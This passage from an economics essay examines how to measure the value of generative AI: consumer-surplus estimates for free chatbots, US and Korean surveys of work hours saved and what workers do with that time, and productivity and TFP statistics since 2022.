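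This method, which is based on time spent, suits entertainment better than chatbots. People tend to stay longer on websites they enjoy, but a good chatbot finishes a task quickly. If a better model cuts the time needed to write an insurance letter from two minutes to one, the value of the time spent falls by half, and so does the estimated surplus unless the elasticity changes. Since ChatGPT took up so little of households' browsing time, the method would probably undervalue it.

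*Is Productivity on Vacation?* (Bridgman, 2020) instead examined whether leisure had become more productive. Bridgman treated leisure as something that households produce with their free time and with recreational durable goods such as televisions and game consoles, and estimated its value from 1948 to 2016. The productivity of leisure time grew more slowly in the digital era than before. Digital goods had little effect because households own few of them relative to the total. Bridgman concluded that failing to count these goods was not a main cause of the slowdown in official productivity.

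His framework can detect gains from durable goods such as a new console, but a free chatbot on an old laptop adds no durable goods, so the finding is weak evidence about free services. The economist Chad Syverson reached a similar conclusion by a different method. According to an article by the commentator Gavyn Davies, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, Syverson found that even the most generous estimate of consumer surplus from digital products could explain only about a third of the $2.7 trillion of output that the US had lost to the slowdown by 2015.

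### Who produces the value of a free service

In 2017 Facebook earned about $25 in advertising revenue per user worldwide, while American users wanted about $500 a year to give it up. Schreyer (2019), in *Accounting for Free Digital Services and Household Production*, asked why a profit-seeking company would not charge for a service that users value at so much more than it earns from advertising. He answered that the $500 measures the value of a different product, the leisure services that households produce for themselves by combining their own time, a computer and Facebook's free network. Facebook supplies only one of these inputs.

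The puzzle is smaller than he suggests, because a company that charges everyone the same price cannot collect the full amount the service is worth to each user. In the AI survey, half of users would give up every chatbot for about $11 a month, so a $20 charge would probably drive most users away, however much the others value the service. His description of production does fit chatbots well, because the user has to write the request, check the answer and fill in the form.

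Schreyer set the value of this household production equal to the cost of the inputs:

$506 a year = $7 for equipment + 243 hours × $2.05

He calculated the $2.05 as the value of an hour on Facebook that balances the equation, and called it a lower bound because it is far below any market wage. A simpler explanation for the low figure is that people who give up Facebook can spend the 243 hours on something else. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, the compensation people ask for is therefore a net benefit, after subtracting the value of their time. The $2.05 is better understood as how much more an hour on Facebook is worth than the next best use of that hour.

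The same distinction explains a large gap between two estimates for Facebook. At $20 an hour, the time Americans spent on it was worth almost $970 billion a year, more than nine times the $102 billion estimate from the choice experiment. The larger figure includes the full value of that time, most of which people would have enjoyed without Facebook.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide GDP-B by ordinary hours worked, and on their preferred estimate Facebook alone raises productivity growth by 0.11 percentage points a year. Schreyer also included the hours that people spend on Facebook. On his measure, productivity growth from 2004 to 2017 was between −0.14 and 0.09 percent a year, depending on how much users benefit from a larger network, compared with the official 1.17 percent. His treatment is more consistent, because a measure that includes what households produce should also include the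 hours they use to produce it. A chatbot that shortens household paperwork would raise productivity on such a measure by reducing those hours.

Schreyer did not want to include leisure services in GDP. Using Facebook fails the third-person criterion, and he saw no reason to count it before unpaid cooking and care. People use AI both for tasks that meet the criterion and for leisure. In the March 2026 survey, 54 percent of users wrote or edited text with AI, which someone else could do for them, while 22 percent used it for self-expression, a category that includes chitchat, games and role play.

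### Three saved hours: a worked example

Suppose a free chatbot saves someone three hours of household paperwork a month, and she values each hour at $20. If she spends the time on leisure, her consumer surplus is up to $60 a month, none of which counts toward GDP. The surplus is smaller if a search engine could have saved one of the three hours anyway, or if she dislikes checking the chatbot's answers.

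If a user values a free chatbot at $60 a month, her surplus is $60. If the price rises to $20 a month and she keeps using it, GDP records the $20 subscription and her surplus falls to $40. A switch from free to paid chatbots can therefore raise recorded output even if the service is no more useful and nobody saves any more time.

| Use of the chatbot | Recorded in GDP | Consumer surplus | Value of the saved time |
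|---|---|---|---|
| Free, saved time goes to leisure | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| $20 subscription, saved time goes to leisure | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| Free, saved time goes to paid work at $20 an hour | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Adding the last two columns, which gives $120 in the first row, counts one gain twice, because the three saved hours are the reason she would want $60 to give up the chatbot. A researcher can report the hours or the surplus, but not their sum. If the chatbot also writes a better letter than she would have, her surplus is larger than the value of the hours, but still includes it.

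The overlap in the bottom row is less obvious. She uses the three hours to earn $60, which enters GDP. She would lose these earnings without the chatbot, so she asks for $60 to give it up. The GDP-B formula adds m to GDP, which gives $120 for a gain of $60.

The survey question covers AI tools used at work as well as at home, and 49 percent of respondents in March 2026 used them for work. They valued AI more highly than other users did, with a median about $9 a month higher after the economists adjusted for other differences. Some of the $172 billion may therefore reflect earnings or output that GDP already includes. The survey does not separate that part from the rest, though a question about private use alone would help.

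### Objections to the estimates

Respondents to the AI surveys knew that they would neither lose access nor receive any money, and people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. In the Facebook experiment, the economists dealt with this problem by telling 2,885 participants that one in every 200 would have their choice carried out, then checking for 30 days whether those people had logged in. A similar test for AI would be harder, because someone could switch to another chatbot or account unnoticed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that any bias is probably similar in each survey, so changes over time are more reliable than levels. That is a reasonable defence of the upward trend, but not of the $172 billion estimate.

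Multiplying a month's valuation by twelve adds uncertainty. The economists suggest people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month. For Facebook, however, hypothetical valuations of a year's access were only about ten times the monthly figure. At that ratio, the AI surplus for March 2026 would be about $144 billion.

Comparisons with GDP raise a different problem, because GDP values goods at their market prices and leaves out consumer surplus on everything, including bread and electricity. If someone pays $3 for a loaf and would have paid $10, GDP includes only the $3. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* divides the original $97 billion by GDP of $29.3 trillion and gets 0.33 percent. Schreyer argues that comparing total surplus with GDP is therefore meaningless. He accepts a comparison based on the value of one more unit, and treats the Facebook figure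 as such a value.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also define one unit as a month of access, and reply that a separate measure of benefits is needed because GDP focuses on production. Their definition does not remove the difficulty, because a month of access includes all of a person's uses of the service that month, from the most valuable to the least. The 0.33 percent gives a sense of scale, but it is not AI's share of the economy.

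People may also ask for a lot of money to give up something they wish they used less. Davies made this point about the internet, writing that most people were by then extremely reliant on or addicted to it. Usage frequency is the strongest predictor of how highly people value AI, and the median valuation is about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users. Both usefulness and dependence would produce this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out "digital addiction" and any loss of expertise.

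The usual reply is that adults are the best judges of what a service is worth to them, and that most respondents used AI for practical purposes such as finding information. This reply is more convincing when people ask a chatbot a tax question than when they spend hours with it for companionship. Even if users judge their own benefit correctly, free services can cause harm elsewhere. In the model in *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change*, companies that compete for people's attention crowd out ordinary innovation, and the lost productivity outweighs the enjoyment of the free products. The model concerns services funded by advertising, so it applies to a chatbot only as far as its company earns money by keeping people online.

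## The US survey of work hours saved by generative AI

Every quarter, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask American workers how much longer their previous week's work would have taken without generative AI. The answers imply that AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. The economists estimated that the savings in late 2024 could have raised US productivity by 1.1 percent. But they did not ask what workers did with the saved time, and assumed it went to work as productive as the rest of their week.

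### The question and its answers

The questions are part of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey that began in April 2020 to track the labour market during the pandemic. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI in the Labor Market* that it now reaches about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 each quarter. The survey company Qualtrics recruits them from a panel of about 15 million Americans who have signed up for surveys, and pays them $1.65 to $2.75 for about ten minutes. The economists weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey.

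People who fill in online surveys for a few dollars may be keener on new software than others of the same age and education, and weighting cannot correct for that. The sample does resemble the workforce in its mix of occupations. Even before weighting, the share of workers in each had a correlation of 0.88 with the official figures.

Respondents who used generative AI for their job in the previous week see a reminder of how many hours they worked that week. They then estimate how many additional hours they would have needed "to complete the same amount of work" without access to generative AI. The possible answers are less than one hour, one, two, three, four, or more than four. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming assign a saving of zero to every employed person who did not use AI that week.

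Assigning zero time savings to people who don't use AI is reasonable for their own work, but it leaves out the effects of their colleagues' use. A manager who never uses AI may receive a report a day earlier because an assistant used AI to write it, or may spend twenty minutes correcting the report.

The answer options have limits too. Respondents cannot say that AI saved them no time or made their work take longer, and "more than four" covers both five hours and fifteen. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports that in November 2024, 33.0 percent of users had saved an hour or less, 26.4 percent two hours, 20.1 percent three hours and 20.5 percent four hours or more. If the lowest group saved one hour each and the highest group four, the average is 2.3 hours. It falls to 2.0 if the lowest group saved nothing, and rises to 3.1 if the highest group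 instead saved eight hours each. The cap at the top could therefore lower the estimate by more than the lack of a "none" option raises it.

The estimates rely on people judging how long their work would have taken without AI. Few people time their tasks with and without AI, so the answers are guesses, and their errors may not cancel out.

### Growth since late 2024

| Quarter | Share of all work hours saved | Minutes per 40-hour week |
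|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.41% | 34 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.62% | 39 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.81% | 43 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.75% | 42 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.00% | 48 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.16% | 52 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.17% | 52 |

The series ends with data for the second quarter of 2026, which the St. Louis Fed published in August. In that quarter, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over the same period, the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. The hours estimates are imprecise because respondents choose from ranges as wide as one to four hours a day. For 2025, the answers were consistent with a share anywhere from 2.0 to 8.1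 percent.

Nearly all of the growth in saved time came from new users. Dividing 2.17 percent by the 39.2 percent of workers who used AI gives an average saving of about 5.5 percent of users' hours, if they work as many hours as other workers. In November 2024 the figure was 5.4 percent. Surprisingly, savings per user barely changed in those eighteen months, even though AI tools improved a great deal. New users may have had less to gain than early ones. The upper limit on the answers may also have hidden an increase, since someone who went from saving five hours a week to saving ten would give the same answer both times.

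Savings vary widely between occupations. In late 2024, computer and mathematical workers used AI in nearly 12 percent of their hours and saved 2.5 percent of their time, while personal service workers used it in 1.3 percent of their hours and saved 0.4 percent. AI use also differs among people in similar jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI exposure explains only about half of the variation in use between workers.

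### From hours saved to productivity

The estimate of 1.1 percent starts from the 5.4 percent of hours that users reported saving in November 2024, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Adding everyone else at zero gives the saving for the whole workforce:

5.4% of users' hours × users' 26% share of all hours ≈ 1.4% of all hours

The 26 percent follows from the other two figures. It is close to the 27 percent of workers who used AI for their job in the previous week, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the journal article on the survey.

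If people used the hours they saved as productively as their other working hours, output per hour would rise by 0.014/(1 − 0.014), or about 1.4 percent. Bick and colleagues got 1.1 percent because they put hours, hourly wages and time savings into a standard model of how an economy produces output. Such models treat a worker's hourly wage as the value of what the worker produces in an hour, so an hour saved by someone earning $60 an hour counts three times as much as one saved by someone earning $20. Since well-paid workers tend to save more time, weighting hours by wages raises the estimate.

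Standard models usually also include capital, which lowers it. A programmer who gets through 2 percent more work still has the same office, computers and servers, so output rises by less than 2 percent. As an illustration, if labour accounts for two-thirds of output and the saving weighted by wages is 1.65 percent, then

productivity gain ≈ 0.67 × 1.65% ≈ 1.1%

The result is sensitive to labour's share of output. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. At that share, the same saving would give a result of about 0.9 percent.

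A larger uncertainty is what people do with the saved time. In a newer model, Bick and colleagues divide each worker's time between three uses: generic tasks done with AI (p), generic tasks done without it (g), and "nuanced" tasks that AI cannot do (n). In simplified form:

generic work = π × p + γ × g

nuanced work = ν × n

p + g + n ≤ 1

The Greek letters are the amounts of work the worker does per unit of time in each use of time. The worker divides the time to maximize earnings, which depend only on output. Idling earns nothing, so the worker in this model never idles, and an hour saved on generic tasks always becomes an hour of other work.

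The estimate of 1.1 percent also assumes that the reported savings are accurate, that firms keep the same staff and equipment, and that the extra work is worth as much as the usual work, which means that customers want it. It leaves out improvements in quality, which matter if people use AI to improve a report rather than finish it sooner.

Bick describes the 1.1 percent as a potential gain between 2022 and the second half of 2024. In an interview for the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), he said the figure would be too high if workers ease up when they finish early, perhaps because their employer does not know they use AI. He expects the easing up to be temporary, because employers will eventually demand more output from people with AI tools. The figure would be too low if firms automate whole tasks and lay off the people who did them, since a survey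 of workers cannot measure those gains.

The economists also calculated that workers were 33 percent more productive in each hour they used AI, and noted that this matches the average result of several randomised experiments. The match is weaker support than it seems, because the 33 percent depends on taking the midpoint of a wide range. People used AI in between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of all work hours in 2024. Dividing the estimated 1.1 percent productivity gain by the midpoint, 3.35 percent, gives 33 percent, but dividing it by the ends of the range gives 85 and 20 percent.

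### If workers idle for half of the saved time

If workers idle for half of the saved time and spend the rest on equally productive work, the gain is half as large.

| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all hours saved | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Productivity gain if people work all of the saved time | 1.1% | 1.3% | about 1.7% |
| Gain if they idle for half of it | 0.55% | 0.65% | about 0.9% |
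| Gain if they idle for all of it | none | none | none |

The 1.3 percent for early 2025 is the survey team's own estimate, reported in SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. The last column applies the same ratio of gain to hours saved, about 0.8, to the latest quarter.

The figure of one half is only an example, although a study of Korean workers provides direct evidence on idling. If people go home early instead of idling, measured productivity rises only to the extent that statisticians record the shorter hours.

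The productivity gain since late 2022 averages around half a percentage point a year if workers spend all the saved time working, and around a quarter of a point if they spend half of it idle.

### Productivity growth since 2022

Nonfarm business productivity grew by 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to the November 2026 release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Compound growth over the three years was 7.7 percent. How much of that growth looks unusual depends on the rate one would have expected.

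| Expected rate | Expected growth, 2022–2025 | Actual growth above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year, the average from 2007 to 2019 | 4.6% | 3.1 points |
| 2.2% a year, the average since 1947 | 6.7% | about 1 point |

Workers reported saving an average of 1.8 percent of their hours in 2025, which implies a productivity gain of about 1.4 percent if they spent all the saved time working. That gain would explain a little under half of the growth above the 2007–2019 rate, or more than all of the growth above the long-run rate. If workers were idle for half the saved time, both shares would halve. The comparison is rough, because the survey includes government workers and the official series does not.

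The timing does not help settle the matter, because productivity grew fastest in 2024 and then slowed, while the share of hours saved kept rising. Single quarters are even less informative. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy investment in AI, but productivity grew only 1.9 percent over the year to that quarter.

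Investment in AI can also raise output per hour even when nobody saves any time, because workers have more equipment. Economists separate the two effects by calculating total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. BEA (2026) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculated TFP for the whole economy in an account they updated in April.

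| Contribution to yearly growth, percentage points | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Capital | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Total growth in output, percent | 2.29 | 2.68 |

The economy grew faster after 2021 because labour contributed more, while TFP growth slowed slightly. About two-thirds of the increase in labour's contribution came from workers without a college degree. If AI raised productivity by 1.1 percent by late 2024, it added almost 0.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the three years, more than half the total. All other sources of TFP growth would then have contributed only about 0.2 points a year, down from 0.66. That is possible, but a smaller AI effect is more plausible.

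The figures for individual industries are more consistent with an AI effect. TFP grew faster than the national average in nine of the eleven industries that use AI most, among them computer systems design, publishing (which includes software) and film and sound recording. BEA does not claim that AI was the cause. Some of these industries, notably computer systems design and publishing, also contributed heavily to TFP growth over the whole period since 1997. To show an effect of AI, one would have to find that TFP growth in the industries that use it most sped up more after 2022 than it did elsewhere.

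Manufacturing accounts for much of the weakness in total TFP growth. Its contribution fell from 0.25 points a year to −0.05, while that of finance and real estate rose from 0.04 to 0.19 and that of other services from 0.10 to 0.28. AI could therefore have raised productivity in office work during a slump in factories. However, real estate is one of the eleven industries, and its figure is unreliable because statisticians use different kinds of prices to measure the output and the capital costs of owner-occupied housing.

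### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They asked about the past three years and the next three, and collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. About nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

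The average gain so far could still be above zero. If one firm in ten became 5 percent more productive and the rest did not change, the average gain across firms of equal size would be 0.5 percent. Executives may also overlook small gains. In a firm of 50 people, a gain of 1.1 percent equals about half of one person's work, and an ordinary change in orders could easily hide it. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so most would have learned little about the gains from their own work.

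Idling would produce the same disagreement between workers and executives. If workers finish early and don't tell the firm, they report a saving in the survey but the firm sees no extra output. The executive survey cannot distinguish idle time from gains that nobody noticed.

Survey estimates of AI use differ widely. A Federal Reserve staff note, summarised by TechInformed, compared three American figures from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of firms used AI, Bick and colleagues found that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and the Atlanta Fed estimated that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The Fed staff attributed the differences partly to question wording and to what respondents know about their own workplace. A small share of firms can also account for a large share of workers if those firms are large.

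### Code written and software released

People can also save time on one task without producing much more in the end. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They had records of when each developer used AI tools, and compared those who adopted a tool with similar developers who did not.

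Demirer and colleagues measured activity mainly by the number of commits, or saved sets of changes to the code. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40 percent. The cumulative increase was 140 percent with interactive coding agents, which carry out instructions while the developer follows along, and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But developers with these tools started only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, according to a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

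They attribute the difference to the steps that still need people, such as deciding what to build and checking whether it works. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they would be needed in fixed proportions. A simple formula with that elasticity shows how a large increase in code can lead to a small increase in output. If AI's contribution rises to 2.8 times its earlier level, human effort stays the same, and the two have equal weight, then

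output = (½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½ × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Output rises by 24 percent, not far from the 30 percent increase in releases. Even if AI's contribution grew without limit, output would rise by only 26 percent, because the human steps would still constrain it. Firms could raise this maximum by speeding up the human steps or giving some of them to AI. The estimate describes only how developers worked during the study period.

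The finding matters for the question about saved hours because a programmer can correctly report that AI saved five hours of coding and still release the software no earlier than without AI, if a colleague has to review it first. If the programmer starts on the next feature, it waits for the same colleague, so the review queue grows unless the reviewer speeds up too. Commits are also an imperfect measure, since an AI agent may save its work in smaller steps than a person would.

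### Whether the gains are already in the statistics

People who think AI is raising productivity can point to productivity growth well above the 2007–2019 rate, and to strong growth where people use AI most. According to a post on Longport, Bick and colleagues found that productivity growth was 2.7 percentage points higher in industries where AI saved one percentage point more of working time. AI could explain some of this difference, but the difference is too large to come from the saved time alone. One point of saved time should add about one point to productivity, even if people spend all of it working. Most of the 2.7 points must come from other features of these industries, such as more investment or better management, unless workers greatly understate the time they save.

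BLS (2026) found that productivity rose in 35 of 46 retail and wholesale industries in 2025, but in only 15 of 30 selected service industries. Sales workers use generative AI less than managers or programmers do, so it is unlikely to explain the broad gains in retail and wholesale.

The best evidence for scepticism is the slow growth of TFP after adjusting for changes in how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that this adjusted measure grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. The share of work hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent over the same period, which by the economists' conversion should alone have raised productivity by about 0.4 percent. However, the TFP figure dates from June, before a September revision of GDP that helped to raise labour productivity growth in 2025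 by 0.2 percentage points.

Company executives also mostly describe the gains as still to come. In the same article, the St. Louis Fed used a language model to sort statements about productivity from roughly 490,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. About 95 percent of the statements that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with about three-quarters of those that did not.

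The official figures probably include some gain already, because two in five workers use these tools every week and at least some of them are probably getting more done. But there is no good evidence that the gain is as large as the survey's conversion implies, and the weak TFP figures and the executives' answers suggest that it is smaller. National data are unlikely to show its size soon, because revisions to the quarterly figures can be larger than the effect researchers are looking for. Records of individual workers offer a better test, and researchers have matched answers about AI from workers in Denmark to their employers' payroll records.

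## Korean workers and idle time at work

The American survey does not show whether people work or idle in the time AI saves them. Two economists at the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, asked Korean workers about active hours and output as well as saved time (Suh and Oh, 2026, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*). They found that AI users worked 3.8 percent fewer hours, but that people who saved more time did not report larger increases in output. They concluded that workers take the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure. They have reasonable evidence that idle time rose, but only weak evidence that output did not rise.

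### The survey questions

Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15 to 64 online between 19 May and 17 June 2025. They over-sampled small occupations to compare many kinds of tasks, then weighted the answers to match the Korean workforce by occupation, age and sex. Of these workers, 37.4 percent had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and most of the results concern this group.

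Respondents first gave their total weekly hours, then their active hours, which exclude breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how AI had changed the weekly hours each task took, for example 30 minutes less a day over five days. Suh and Oh divided the total change by active hours to get the share of time saved. For each task, respondents also rated their current output against a pre-AI level of 100 and said whether the task gave them a sense of achievement.

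### Time, output and satisfaction

A saving of 3.8 percent is about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. If non-users count as saving nothing, as in the American survey, the saving for the whole workforce is 1.4 percent.

Many users saved no time. Hours had not fallen for 54.1 percent of users, according to Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*, which covers an earlier report from the same survey. A small group saved more than 20 percent. Savings were largest in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8 percent) and in developing teaching materials (9.8 percent). Ten of the 156 tasks that Suh and Oh compared took longer with AI, mostly tasks that involve physical coordination or customer complaints. On average, one task accounted for about 70 percent of a user's total saving.

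The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. In a regression that adjusted for age, education, occupation and other characteristics, each additional percentage point of time saved was associated with a 0.000-point change in output (standard error 0.162). The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points.

Users who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs. On a scale from −5 to +5, satisfaction rose by 0.39 points with each additional ten percentage points of time saved, compared with 0.07 points for the same increase in output. Each figure holds the other change constant, so people seem to like saving time even when they produce no more. The effect is small, at about 0.15 points for the average time saving of 3.8 percent, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may give more favourable answers about both time savings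 and job satisfaction.

### Why the correlation says little about average output

A correlation shows whether two things vary together, not their average levels. If every user produced 5 percent more, regardless of how much time they saved, the correlation between time saved and the change in output would still be zero. Suh and Oh report the correlation but not the average change in output, which they would need to support their conclusion.

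The wording of the time question makes a low correlation between time saved and output likely even if AI raises output. Respondents reported changes in the weekly hours a task took, so someone who used all the saved time to do more of the same task would report no saving. For example, among four clerks, one might do the same work in 10 percent less time, another might do 10 percent more work in the same time, a third might do both, and the fourth might see no change. The correlation between time saved and output would be zero, even though average output would rise by 5 percent.

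Some respondents may instead have reported how much less time they needed for a fixed amount of work, as in the American survey. The regression would then be more informative. If workers put all the saved time into equally productive work, each point of time saved should add about one point of output, but the 95 percent interval runs only from −0.32 to +0.32. This would be good evidence that workers did not reuse all the saved time that way, provided that the answers about output can be taken at face value.

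There is reason to doubt users' reports of how AI affected their output. In the survey, 36.1 percent said their output had fallen, and it is hard to believe that more than a third of the people who use a tool at work get less done because of it. Of those who reported a fall, 40.4 percent said one reason was that they were not yet used to AI. That is plausible for some of them, but people who find that a chatbot slows them down can usually stop using it.

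It seems at least as likely that respondents misunderstood the question, which asks about their "individual output volume". An office worker who hands a quarter of the drafting to a chatbot might answer 75, meaning the part still done by hand. People who save the most time have probably handed over the most work, so such answers would hide a real link between saved time and output. Others may have answered 80 because business was slow that spring. In a later note on the same survey, *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가* ("Does adopting AI raise productivity?"), Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026) warn that the output answers may contain errors and biases.

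A user who produces the same amount in 3.8 percent fewer active hours is more productive in the ordinary sense, producing about 4 percent more per active hour. This gain does not show up in official statistics if the worker spends the saved time idle at the desk. But if average output among users also fell by 3.8 percent, output per active hour did not rise. The missing figure for average output is therefore needed to assess both output per active hour and productivity as officially measured.

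### Where the saved time went

The 1.3-point rise in on-the-job leisure is too small to account for all the saved time. The rise is a share of total time at work, while the 3.8 percent time saving is a share of active hours, so the comparison depends on how much of the week users were active to begin with. The table shows three possibilities for a 40-hour week.

| Active hours before AI | Time saved | Extra idle time | Remainder |
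|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 91 minutes | 31 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 36 | 82 minutes | 31 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 32 | 73 minutes | 31 minutes | 42 minutes |

Idle time therefore accounted for between a third and somewhat over two-fifths of the time saved. Some workers may have used the rest to go home earlier. For example, a worker with 36 active hours a week would match both published figures by leaving a total of 57 minutes earlier and idling for 25 more minutes. Other workers may have spent the time on tasks they had not picked from the list, such as meetings or helping a colleague. That work may have benefited the firm in ways the output question did not cover.

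A simpler explanation is that the 1.3 points describe all workers, although Suh and Oh attribute the figure to users. If active hours fell by 1.4 percent across the workforce and people stayed at work as long as before, the idle share would rise by about 1.3 points, and idle time would account for the whole saving. Their results by occupation seem to contain a similar error. They describe savings of 2.8 percent for professionals and 1.9 percent for administrative staff as averages among users, but no occupation has a higher figure than professionals. If these were averages among users, the average for all users could not be 3.8 percent, so the figures almost certainly include people who do not use AI.

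The Bank of Korea economists estimated that the saved time could raise official productivity by up to 1.0 percent if workers spent all of it producing more. If workers idled for about a third to two-fifths of it, the upper limit would fall to between 0.6 and 0.7 percent, and if they idled for all of it, the official figures would show no gain.

### A model of efficiency, friction, leisure and fulfilment

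Suh and Oh explain their results with a model in which a worker values three things:

U = u(C, L, M)

C is consumption, which depends on pay, L is leisure, including leisure on the job, and M is fulfilment from work. Fulfilment is the sum over all tasks of the time spent on a task, ℓ, multiplied by how meaningful the worker finds it, ω:

M = ω₁ℓ₁ + ω₂ℓ₂ + …

AI changes how much the worker gets done in an hour of a given task. If that amount was τ before, it becomes

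τ with AI = (1 + α) × τ − κ

where α is the proportional gain from AI and κ is friction, meaning the effort of writing prompts, checking answers and coordinating with others. Suppose a clerk drafts four letters an hour and AI speeds up the drafting by half. That would make six letters, but if checking costs the equivalent of one letter, the clerk finishes five. If checking costs two and a half, the clerk finishes three and a half and would have been better off without AI. This could explain why some users reported that tasks took longer.

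A worker who becomes more efficient can produce more, work less hard, or switch to more satisfying tasks. If AI does a clerk's filing and the clerk spends the saved time advising customers, the job becomes more fulfilling even if output and hours stay the same. But if AI takes over the advising, the clerk may be left with more filing, and the less fulfilling work offsets some of the benefit of extra leisure. In the survey, the share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others, and relatively few workers were clearly better off in both time and tasks.

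The model shows how AI could make workers better off without raising output. It does not help establish whether output was in fact flat, because it is equally compatible with workers producing more.

### Idle time in American diaries

Suh and Oh relied on workers' own estimates of their active hours. Researchers can also measure on-the-job leisure with time diaries such as the American Time Use Survey, which records where people were as well as what they were doing. In *Not Working at Work*, Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh (2015) used this survey to identify time that employees spent at the workplace mainly doing something other than work. Their data covered 35,548 workdays from 2003 to 2012, and their main analysis excluded the self-employed.

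Employees spent an average of 34 minutes a day at the workplace not working, or 6.9 percent of their time there. They spent about 19 of those minutes eating, 11 on leisure and exercise, and a few on cleaning and other activities. A third of employees reported no such time, and the rest averaged about 50 minutes. These figures exclude breaks taken away from the workplace, such as lunch in a café.

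These figures are probably too low, because people leave many short breaks out of their diaries. Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh point out in *Unemployment and Effort at Work*, the later journal version, that people are unlikely to think their employer will see a confidential diary. That is a good reason to doubt that people lie deliberately, but it doesn't address the breaks they forget.

An increase the size of the Korean one would be hard to detect in a single year of American diaries. If idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points for the 37 percent of workers who use AI, average idle time across all workers would rise by about half a point, or two and a half minutes a day. Perhaps 1,600 of the roughly 6,100 diaries for 2025 describe an employee's workday, judging by the share in earlier years. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the increase.

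### Unemployment and the risk of being caught

In the diaries, fewer employees report any idle time when unemployment is high, but those who do report more of it. As state unemployment rises from roughly 2 to 14 percent, the full range in the data, the share of employees with any idle time falls by 6.1 percentage points. Among those who still idle, the idle share of the workday rises by 2.0 points from an average of 10 percent. The second effect is larger, so average idle time rises by up to 1.3 points. This net increase is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for occupation, industry, state and month, but the two opposite effects are.

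Burda and colleagues explain the first effect with a model in which a worker weighs the pleasure of idling against the risk of losing the job. People differ in how much they like to idle, and a worker idles only if that preference exceeds a threshold:

threshold = (θ × (w − b) − f × E) ÷ (r + δ)

Here θ is the chance of being caught and fired, w the wage, b the worker's income if unemployed, and f the chance of finding a new job. E is the average taste for idling, r the interest rate and δ the rate at which jobs end for other reasons. High unemployment lowers f, which raises the threshold, so fewer people idle. The second effect may arise because firms with too few orders keep their staff and tolerate some slack, or because idling is less embarrassing when colleagues are not busy either.

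The model correctly predicts some other patterns in the diaries. Employees were about 2.7 percentage points more likely to report idle time where the maximum unemployment benefit was $100 a week higher, and better-paid employees were less likely to report any. The model also has an implication for AI that Burda and colleagues did not consider. If AI cuts the time a report takes from three hours to two and the manager doesn't know, the manager cannot easily tell that the third hour is idle. The chance of being caught and the threshold both fall, so more people idle until managers learn how long the work takes.

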